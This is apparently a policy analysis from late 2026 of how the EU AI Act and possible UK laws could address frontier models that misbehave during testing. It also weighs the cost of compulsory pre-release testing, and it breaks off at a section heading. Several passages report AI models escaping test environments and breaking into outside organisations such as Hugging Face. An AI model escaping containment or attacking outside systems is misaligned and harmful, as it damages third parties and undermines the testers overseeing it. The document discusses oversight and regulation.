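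AISI also handled the aftermath fairly well. It published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert, even though doing so meant embarrassing both itself and a company it depends on for access. It contacted GitHub, which hosted the software project, and other affected parties, and it planned an independent review by METR.

Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos 5.1 about five weeks after that report, but the White House's request explains the decision better, and Anthropic and AISI later published their October investigations together. Still, a state tester with no right of access has to worry about how a company will react to such a report, even if the company never intends to retaliate.

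AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It has also added checks that agents can solve a task by the intended route. A fully simulated world, like the one in GPT-6 Astra's conduct test, protects outsiders but makes it easier for a model to conclude that nobody in it is real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks are important evidence even if it suspected its targets didn't exist.

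## EU enforcement and the dispute over unreleased models

As of early December 2026, there were no publicly known fines under the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's first serious cases concern models that misbehaved during testing, and lawyers disagree about how far, if at all, the Act covers testing.

### From a request for information to a fine

The European Commission normally starts by requesting documents and other information from a provider to check compliance. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of the request. Before the request is sent, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which can clear up gaps in the paperwork.

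If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedural rules, confirms that the Office can demand the model's weights, access to the hosting infrastructure and whatever access the provider's own employees have. The Office can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

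Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then require a provider to:

- comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as keeping documentation and appointing an EU representative
- add safeguards, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk
- restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it

The list does not mention Article 55, which contains the testing and safety duties for models with systemic risk. If Model A's developer had tested the model badly, the Commission could fine the developer, but it would apparently have to evaluate the model before ordering better safeguards, and evaluations take scarce staff. The Commission could restrict sales without an evaluation, but that would be a drastic response to one weak test. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can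 make binding.

Article 101 of the AI Act caps the fines the European Commission can impose at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €30 million could in theory be fined half its annual turnover, though the fine must be proportionate.

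The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can do so for breaking the Act's rules, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a required measure. It can also fine a provider for a late, incomplete or misleading answer to an information request, even if the model is safe. In setting the amount, the Commission considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what the provider had promised under the Code of Practice.

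### The provider's rights and the power to block a launch

To fine a provider, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, a week longer than in the draft described in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. It must make its case in at most 50 pages, not counting evidence.

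The company can see the Commission's file only after it receives the findings. Its outside lawyers and experts can generally read the documents in full, but its own staff get versions without other firms' business secrets. The industry is small, so some of the evidence could easily come from a competitor.

A company fined by the Commission can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, adds procedural rights from the EU's general law on product supervision where the Act's own rights are not enough.

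The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if the case is in court.

The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and require measures without opening formal proceedings. Opening them therefore mainly shows that it is considering a fine.

The Commission can also order interim measures before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only evidence that, at first sight, the provider has broken the Act. The measures explicitly include keeping a model off the market. EU law doesn't require official approval for a release, but the Commission can use this power to stop a particular one.

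Suppose the AI Office learned on 28 August that Model A's developer had skipped its cyber tests and planned to launch on 1 September. The missing tests would probably be enough evidence of a breach, and the Office could argue that releasing the model without them posed an urgent risk. But someone, perhaps a whistleblower, would have to tell the Office, because the developer does not have to submit its Model Report until launch day.

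A provider might challenge such an order by arguing that the Commission's authority to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines is a narrow basis for a power to block a product. The Commission could reply that Article 93 of the Act already lets it restrict a model's availability, so the new rule only lets it act sooner. The Commission does not appear to have used the new power yet, so no court has had to decide whether it is lawful.

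### Enforcement from August to December 2026

Most of the incidents now at issue became public just before the Commission's powers took effect.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI models escape a test environment and interact with RubyGems, a public library of software packages |
| July | OpenAI discloses that two of its models broke into Hugging Face |
| End of July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three outside organisations |
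| 2 August | The Commission gains its powers to investigate and fine |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 18 September | Google discloses that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test |
| 14 October | Euronews reports formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal cases against both |

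The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. In EU competition cases, a company can decline to answer a "simple request" without being fined, but Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such exception. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the questions covered protection against security threats, independent external testing and monitoring after release. The Commission separately pressed providers that had not published summaries of their training data.

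Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that these first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily. The Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). These requests put more pressure on the companies because an incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

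The Commission had not opened the formal cases by 6 December. Bloomberg reported that they could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisations. If they had, it would be easier to show a risk at EU level.

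Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute has called the requests a necessary first step but "not enough to enforce the AI Act". He is right, but four months is early to expect a fine from an office that is still hiring. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, made a better criticism when he told Soares that providers can say they have fixed the problem or replaced the model. He wants regulators to specify which safeguards they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company solves its safety problems.

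### The case that testing is exempt

OpenAI and Anthropic can rely on Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The break-ins happened during tests, so on a simple reading the Act did not apply to them.

Other parts of the Act support this reading. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion, and Recital 97 in the Act's preamble states that providers' obligations "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market". The law firm Bird & Bird, summarising the Commission's guidelines, also treats placing a model on the market as a condition for the Act to apply to its provider.

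Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation", built around events such as placing a product on the market. He told Soares that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions", but did not call it unlawful. According to Constantin, other lawyers argue that the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

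A broad exemption also has a decent practical justification. Testers can't find out whether a model can hack without letting it try. If an accident during a test could cost hundreds of millions of euros, a developer might run easier tests or keep quiet about what went wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publicly disclosed their incidents, which regulators should want to encourage.

### The case that the Act applies

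The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. The Commission's notice on the start of enforcement named loss of control and cyber offence among those risks, and the July break-ins arguably involved both. The Commission applies the rules for general-purpose models to the models inside agents, so the rules still apply when companies call the programs involved agents.

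The Act's text partly supports the Commission. Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. The duty to notify the Commission can arise before training starts, so lawmakers meant some duties to begin before release. The Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, requires risk assessment throughout the "entire model lifecycle", including development before a model reaches the market. However, neither a voluntary code nor the Commission's guidelines can extend the Act to activities that the Act exempts.

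One way to reconcile these provisions is to treat a model's release as making its earlier development subject to review. If Model A reaches the market on 1 September, the Commission can ask whether its developer assessed the risks properly in June. If the developer instead abandons Model A in August, the Commission could not fine it for poor tests in June. This reading fits most of the text, but it awkwardly allows a developer whose model caused serious damage in testing to avoid liability under the Act by never releasing it.

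The Commission may not need this theory for the Hugging Face case. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market, the testing took place after release, and Article 2(8) would not help OpenAI much. Even an unreleased version of Sol could count as on the market if it came from the same pre-training run as a released version.

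OpenAI could use this broad definition of a model in its defence. If the first version from that pre-training run reached the market before August 2025, OpenAI would have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 2(8) also contains an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act does cover. The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing once a model entered a real company's network. But the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Nobody intended these models to attack Hugging Face, so the exception fits an accidental escape much less well than a planned trial with real customers.

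The duty to report serious incidents gives the Commission another argument. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on the RubyGems incident in May. The Commission could hardly consider that report compulsory if it thought the Act exempted all testing. Its position gives companies a difficult choice, because filing a report may look like admitting that the Act applies. A sensible lawyer would probably file anyway and state that the company does not accept that the Act applies.

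Benifei, the member of the European Parliament, also believes that the AI Office has the powers it needs. But he described its power to restrict or recall dangerous models as covering those "placed on the EU market", which leaves open whether it covers unreleased models.

### Timing and negligence

Even if the Act covers the tests, the timing of the break-ins complicates any fine. The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August 2026, after the break-ins. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure on 31 July. The companies could argue that a penalty should not apply to conduct that predates it, and that the AI Office had promised to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith until 2 August.

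The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued after 2 August. These could include an incident report still missing in September, a risk assessment that omitted the break-in, or an incomplete answer to the autumn requests. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would be strongest if the failure lasted into August.

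The Commission must also find intention or negligence. Gori compares the problem with EU product liability law, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it didn't want an incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent one.

Examining prevention seems the better approach, and it would make OpenAI's position harder than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI's models had already escaped a test in May, so the company could more easily have foreseen the second escape in July, if it knew about the first by then. A mistake in a third party's test environment led to Anthropic's three cases. That may reduce Anthropic's blame, but a provider that hires an outside firm to run dangerous tests should still check the firm's work.

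The Commission has the stronger case if the tests involved a version of a model already on the EU market and the companies' failures continued into August, while the companies do if the models were new and they had dealt with the problem by then.

### A model used only inside its developer's company

Suppose a Californian developer trains Model B, which is better than any model on sale, and uses it only to write code and design experiments for the next model. The developer might keep Model B internal permanently or only until launch. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025).

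Under Recital 97, the Act doesn't cover purely internal use of a model unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. If Model B only summarised staff meetings, the Act very probably wouldn't cover it. If it wrote much of the training code for a model that Europeans later bought, the Commission could call it essential to that product. The developer would reply that human engineers could have written the same code more slowly. The Act doesn't define "essential", so either side could be right.

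Pistillo makes a more general argument for covering internal models:

1. A useful internal model is normally part of a larger system, with tools and permission to act.
2. A provider that supplies such a system "for own use in the Union" puts it into service.
3. Under Recital 97, a model built into the provider's own system counts as placed on the market once that system is in service.

If this reading is right, the testing exemption ends when staff start using the model for real work, even if no customer ever sees it. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would then cover a simple AI system used inside a company but not the company's most capable and potentially most dangerous model.

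The argument's main weakness is the phrase "in the Union" when all of Model B's users are in California. The argument is much stronger if the developer's engineers in Dublin also use the model. Pistillo also suggests that the Act could apply if the output of a system in the United States reached staff in the EU. That reading seems too broad, because a single emailed report might be enough for the Act to apply. The argument also relies on a recital, which can help a court interpret the Act's articles but can't override them.

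Developers could invoke a separate exemption in Article 2(6) for AI made and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. He borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from work to develop a product or improve production. A small model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would probably qualify, but Model B would not, because its purpose is to help build the next product.

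The comparison with chemicals is imperfect. Some science is done on an enormous scale, as Pistillo concedes with the example of the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data-protection law treats research much more broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. A general-purpose model that a company builds partly to improve its products can't easily meet Article 2(6)'s requirement that science be the sole purpose, though a developer could argue that making better AI is science even when it leads to a product.

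Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which favours closer outside scrutiny of internal models, but he concludes that their status under the Act "remains an open question". California's law on frontier models avoids the problem by expressly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. EU lawmakers could do the same with a short amendment.

### A model released only to selected partners

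In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software, but did not launch it generally. Under the AI Act, a provider places a model on the market if it supplies the model for use in the EU in the course of business, even if access is restricted or free.

If a bank in Frankfurt had used Mythos Preview to check its own software, Anthropic would very probably have placed the model on the EU market that day. It probably would not have done so if every partner was American and used the model only in the United States. An American company with engineers in Munich is harder to classify. A contract that clearly prohibited use in the EU would support Anthropic's argument that it had not placed the model on the market there, and one that allowed partners to use the model anywhere would weaken that argument.

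Anthropic could also argue that a preview is part of testing. That argument would be convincing for an external evaluator who received the model to look for dangerous abilities and report back. It is less convincing for partners who used the model to protect their own systems, because they were benefiting from a working product. Calling a release a "preview" shouldn't change this, or companies could avoid the Act for as long as they kept the label.

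*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Mythos and reached an agreement in June. At that time, the Commission could not fine a provider for refusing access. It now can, but only if the AI Act applies to the model, and a developer may be able to keep a powerful model outside the Act by limiting it to American partners. The model could still attack a network in Europe if it escaped or someone stole it.

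*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act does not allow for the common practice of publishing models and code alongside scientific papers. A university team that posts a model on Hugging Face may therefore take on duties that a frontier developer can avoid by sharing a far more powerful model only with companies outside the EU.

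## UK powers and the argument over compulsory testing

No British law requires a developer to let anyone test a frontier model before release. Politicians in London are still arguing about whether to pass one, and AISI's loss of access to new models in September made that argument more urgent. The EU already has the AI Act, and lawyers in Brussels are arguing about how much of a developer's internal work it covers.

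Parliament has come closest to compulsory testing with a clause on AI agents, which the House of Lords added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 26 October 2026. Ministers and critics disagree about whether the clause could apply to companies that develop models, or only to the hospitals and power companies that use them.

### What ministers can order today

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Keir Starmer's government planned a law to make voluntary tests compulsory, but later abandoned it. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister, has not revived the plan.

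Ministers have firmer powers over British buyers of risky technology. They used a 2021 telecoms law to order phone companies to remove equipment from China's Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, would also let them give national-security directions to operators in other essential sectors. A minister could conceivably use such a power to stop a water company from using a particular model. But ministers would only do this once the model was on sale, and doing so would not reveal what the model can do.

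### The clause on AI agents

The Bill would update the 2018 cyber security rules for organisations that provide essential services. The government introduced it in November 2025 to protect public services, national security and economic stability, according to the UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) notes that in May 2026 the government carried the unfinished Bill over into the next parliamentary session.

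The government added AI agents to the Bill late and quickly. On 12 October, the minister for AI told MPs in a written statement (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*) that the government was considering how the Bill could deal better with AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control. The statement gave three examples: reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that run across several organisations, and learning from incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled its amendment on 19 October and promised regulations and a consultation with industry. Peers added the clause a week later.

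*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), written two days before the Lords debate, gives the fullest critical account of the clause. Smith reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers test their models and penalise those that refuse.

Most of the detail would come in regulations, which would have to specify which organisations must act, what counts as an adequate test and whether testing must happen before release. For the wider regime, the Bill as introduced capped fines at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the AI regulations used the same limit, a developer with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £800 million.

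Peers agreed to the clause at report stage, usually their last chance to make substantial changes. The Bill began in the Commons, so MPs must also accept the clause before it can become law. Even then, it would have little effect until ministers had consulted industry and made the regulations. Smith complained that the Lords debate was likely to be the only real chance to scrutinise the clause. This is slightly overstated because the consultation would allow some further scrutiny, but Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them.

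### Whether a model developer could be a critical supplier

In its factsheet, the government describes the clause as narrow and aimed at operators of essential services. Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could be covered as a critical supplier.

The UK government explains that the Bill lets regulators designate the most important suppliers to essential and digital services as critical suppliers, which must then meet cyber requirements. As introduced, the Bill sets roughly four conditions for designation. The firm must directly supply a provider of an essential or digital service and rely on computer systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must be capable of disrupting the service, and the disruption must be likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life.

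Suppose an electricity network buys access to Model A directly from its developer and uses an agent built on it to balance the supply of power. If the developer's servers failed or someone tampered with them, homes could lose electricity. A regulator would have a good case for designating the developer. This would be true even of an American developer, because the Bill covers organisations that provide relevant services in the UK wherever they are established, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

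If the network instead bought the agent from a software firm in Leeds, that firm would be the direct supplier. Model A's developer would only supply the firm, so it probably wouldn't count as a critical supplier. Nor does the developer become a critical supplier just because a data centre hosts Model A, since the data centre is supplying the developer.

Smith also thinks the developer of an open-weight model could be covered, though this is the hardest case to make under the ordinary conditions. A water company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers does not depend on the developer's systems, so an incident at the developer would not affect the water supply.

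Designation on its own would mostly oblige a developer to secure the systems it uses to supply the service. Only the new AI regulations could add a duty to test what the model might do. An unreleased model also has no customers, so it can't be critical to anyone. Ministers might still cover an unreleased model by placing duties on a developer that a regulator had already designated for an earlier one. That would be an indirect way to legislate for testing, and it would miss any developer whose models no essential service uses.

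The factsheet describes the clause's purpose fairly, and Narayan's three examples support that description, but Smith is the better guide to what a future minister might do with the power. A minister's assurance in Hansard, the official record of debates, would not settle how the power could be used, because courts normally use such statements only when a law's wording is unclear. A developer that wanted certainty would need a limit in the clause itself.

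### The committee's ten gaps

Some MPs want a law written for frontier models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

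In its report of 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British AI safety law. A compulsory test before release would close only some of them. The answers in the table are based on what a test can do, not on any such rating by the committee.

| Gap in the UK framework | Would a compulsory pre-release test close it? |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | No, and testers would need one to judge the results |
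| No statutory power of access to models | Yes |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Largely, if the testers are independent of the developer |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | No |
| No safety evidence required before release | Yes |
| No mandatory incident reporting | No |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | No |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Partly, by giving a warning before anyone can download the weights |
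| Inadequate liability and redress | No |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No |

The effect of a testing law would depend mostly on whether it included pass thresholds and a power to halt deployment. Without them, AISI could test a model and find alarming results, but the developer could still release it, much as it can now. If Parliament added both, a developer could not lawfully sell a model that failed, and the scheme would be close to licensing. People who say they support "mandatory testing" may mean either arrangement, and the objections to licensing are much stronger.

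The committee recommends that the government set out a strategy showing how existing and new laws would work together. It thinks five approaches may be necessary: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. With a duty to prevent harm, officials would not have to specify every test. But until something went wrong, a regulator would find it hard to prove that a developer had broken the duty.

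The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants an oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Members of the House of Lords have called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). A shutdown power would be useful in a crisis, but ministers would still need a way to learn that a model was dangerous.

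### What a testing law would have to achieve

The argument for compulsory testing has four premises. Tests reveal severe dangers in time, voluntary access fails when the country most needs it, a British statute would bind foreign developers, and the gain exceeds the cost of delay. If all four are true, Parliament should pass a law. A simple formula shows how they fit together:

expected benefit per model = *q* × (1 − *v*) × *d* × *f* × *L*

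- *q* is the chance that a new model would lead to a severe harm.
- *v* is the chance that AISI would have tested the model anyway, by agreement.
- *d* is the chance that a test reveals the danger in time.
- *f* is the chance that the law then leads someone to prevent the harm.
- *L* is the size of the loss.

Nobody knows these numbers, but because the terms multiply, a law can be nearly worthless if a single one is close to zero, even when the possible loss is very large. Excellent tests achieve little if the developer can ignore the law, for example, and even a strict law adds little if AISI would have seen the same models anyway.

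### Whether tests reveal the danger in time

Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), supported pre-release testing in a speech at the Doha Forum on 5 December. Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026) reports that the service is tracking the risk that rogue actors will use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons and to attack infrastructure. Metreweli asked American and Chinese developers to let independent testers examine their models before launch, according to Lin (2026), in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*. Because her request was to developers, the speech supports early testing more clearly than it supports a law requiring it.

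Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, quotes Metreweli as saying, "Released models cannot be recalled." This is true of open-weight models but too strong for hosted ones, which a developer can take off sale. Anthropic withdrew its widely available model Fable in 2026 because of American export controls, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. Withdrawing a hosted model can't undo an attack that someone has already carried out, but the argument for testing in advance is strongest for open-weight models.

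Metreweli also compared AI testing with the safety assessments used for aircraft and medicines. The comparison is useful on timing, but regulators in those industries can refuse approval, and they have had decades to learn which tests predict accidents. AI testers are good at showing that a model can hack, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. They are much slower at measuring how much a model could help with biological weapons, and they can't be sure that a model that behaves well in a test will behave well outside it. Therefore, *d* is probably high for cyberattacks and much lower for the other dangers on Metreweli's list.

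A statute could raise it somewhat by guaranteeing enough time for testing. If the law had required the 20 business days that the EU's Code suggests, OpenAI would have had to give GPT-6.2 Astra to AISI by 20 October, three weeks earlier than it did.

AISI's budget is also a limit. Metreweli contrasted more than £2 trillion of annual worldwide spending on AI with £80 million a year for AISI, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The ratio is more than 25,000 to one, though much of the spending pays for chips and data centres that AISI would never need to test. If a law required AISI to test every frontier model without increasing its budget, the result could easily be more tests of lower quality.

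### Whether voluntary access fails when it matters

AISI's experience in September shows that voluntary access can fail, in that case probably because of a request from the White House. It is weaker evidence that access fails when the UK most needs it. The companies most likely to refuse a test are those that expect a bad result, but there is no public example of a developer withholding a model from AISI for that reason.

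According to Narayan's October statement, ministers and officials responded by talking to the laboratories and the US government for several weeks, partly at the Dumfries House gathering and partly at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Narayan then confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The outcome was good, but AISI can't plan its tests very far ahead if it needs diplomacy to get access to new models.

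A better version of the premise is that access fails unpredictably. Nobody knows in advance which model will be dangerous, so a random gap of a few weeks in access might include that model. For developers with no agreement, such as some Chinese developers of open-weight models, the gap is permanent.

The government partly accepts this argument. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the break-in at Hugging Face, and whether the government was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan conceded in a statement that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess their own risks. The statement offered more expertise and better incident response, but no right of access for AISI.

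Compulsory testing could also make developers less cooperative, since they cooperate with AISI partly because it has no powers. If a law required access, a company's lawyers might advise it to give only what the law demanded. Parliament could reduce this problem by keeping AISI as the tester and giving any power to impose penalties to a separate body, though developers would still worry that the two bodies shared information.

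### Whether Britain can bind foreign developers

The committee points out that firms in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. But a UK law can set conditions on what those firms sell in Britain. The EU's AI Act sets such conditions for the EU market, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set them for foreign companies that serve British customers.

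A British testing law would be easiest to enforce against a company like OpenAI, which has paying customers and staff in the UK. It would be much harder to enforce against a Chinese developer that had no British office and posted its model's weights on a public website. The government could fine the developer but might never collect the money. It could also make British cloud companies stop hosting the model, but anyone with enough computing power could still run it privately.

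A law that applied only when a model went on sale in Britain would also miss models used inside a laboratory in California, which is one of the committee's ten gaps. An American company could face contradictory orders if British law required it to share a model with AISI and the US government forbade it. The company would almost certainly obey the US government and keep the model off the British market until the dispute was over.

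That could be a fairly common problem. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) sums up other countries' dependence with the line "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier", and notes that China could also restrict its companies' future models. The paper reports that the French president warned against building on models that someone could switch off overnight.

A statute would therefore bind most companies that want to sell in the UK, but couldn't make them sell there. This gives Britain some bargaining power, though much less than the EU, which has more than six times as many people. Blocking a model would also have limited effect. If Britain blocked Model A while Americans could buy it, a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital, and the hospital's security team would not have it. A British test would prevent harm mainly by leading the developer to fix the model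 everywhere, or by giving defenders time to prepare.

### Reynolds's case against acting alone

In a BBC interview the day after Metreweli's speech, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a testing law (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). Reynolds argued that the best models appear first in the United States and, after a delay, in China. He said a British law would be "counterproductive" if it cut off the country's access to those models. He added, "This is not something any one country could pass a law for".

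He is right about where the models come from, and there is good evidence that Britain needs them for its defence. Narayan reports that two government pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. Smith cites a flaw that someone found with OpenAI's tools in PHP, a programming language behind most websites. A country without such models would still have the flaws, and attackers elsewhere could use the models to look for them.

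It is doubtful that a law would lead to a loss of access. The words Faisal quotes are conditional, and Reynolds gave no example of a developer threatening to leave. He also seems to have been answering the case for a law to slow AI down. A duty to let AISI run tests for a few weeks is much milder, and the leading American companies already accept such tests voluntarily. It would be odd for them to give up British customers because the tests had become compulsory.

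The EU's experience so far also counts against his argument. Its testing duties have applied since August 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell their models there. But a British law that made developers wait for AISI's results would go further than the EU's and cover a smaller market, so the comparison is only moderately reassuring.

Reynolds's strongest reply might be that the US government could treat a new British demand on American companies as unfriendly, and Britain recovered its access in October through goodwill. This is speculative, but a minister responsible for trade has reason to worry about it. Relying on that goodwill also weakens his case, since Britain had no testing law in September and lost access anyway.

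### What the study of delayed releases shows

The best evidence on whether rules keep models out of the EU and the UK is the study by the research centre GovAI that includes Fable's withdrawal. GovAI's researchers collected data on 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared each release in the EU and the UK with the US release, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

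| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, compared with the US | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in getting the top-ranked model | 71 days, once, for a web app | None |

These percentages correspond to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. The researchers attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in their data mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as too little computing power or poor support for local languages. The total of 68 is close to the sum of the two markets' figures, so it probably double-counts models delayed in both.

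Data protection law was the main regulatory cause of delayed releases, especially its rules on training models with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*). But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

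The study shows how often delays happened better than it shows why. Companies don't always explain a delay, and a company that dislikes a rule has a reason to blame the rule. Counting releases also gives a minor image tool the same weight as the best model in the world. None of these countries required a government test before release, so the study can't measure what such a test would do.

Comparing the UK with the EU is more informative, because their data-protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced those laws more aggressively and took longer to explain how the rules applied to language models. If so, a clear British testing law with a fixed timetable might cause less delay than a vague one, even if it required more. Other differences between the two markets, such as the number of languages, could explain part of the gap.

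Smith cites the 7% figure as evidence that regulatory friction "is already delaying" British access. The study gives only limited support for this claim. Delays generally became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model reached the UK or the EU late. The researchers suggest that American national-security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than regulation.

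### Weighing the delay

The committee cites an estimate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British economic output. During a four-week delay to the newest model, businesses would still have the previous one, which does most of the same work. The delay would cost about £29 million if the newest model accounted for 1% of the gain, and about £2.9 billion if it accounted for all of it.

For the benefit, suppose that one new model in 100 would cause a loss of £20 billion, and that both *d* and *f* are 50%. If voluntary agreements already cover 80% of models, a law is worth

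0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × £20 billion = £10 million per model.

That is less than the cost of waiting. If voluntary agreements covered only 20% of models, the benefit would rise to £40 million and the law would be worthwhile. With these invented numbers, the benefit equals the cost when agreements cover about 42% of models. If the possible loss were £200 billion, as it could be in a severe pandemic, the law would be worthwhile even if agreements covered 80%. Supporters and opponents may therefore disagree more about how bad the worst case is and how long AISI's agreements will last than about testing itself.

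Parliament could also make the delay much shorter. A law could give AISI access for 20 business days while the developer finished its own tests, then allow the release whatever AISI found. Developers that follow the EU's Code already have to prepare a Model Report, and Britain could accept the same document. OpenAI handed over GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November, so a strict 20-business-day rule would have moved the British launch from 17 November to 8 December. If OpenAI had handed it over on 20 October, there would have been no delay.

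A law this modest would make AISI's access depend less on a company's willingness to cooperate, and Reynolds's objection is much weaker against it than against a licence. It would not stop a developer determined to release a dangerous model, so some supporters would think it pointless. It also would not solve the problem of an American order to withhold a model.

### The Manchester Compact

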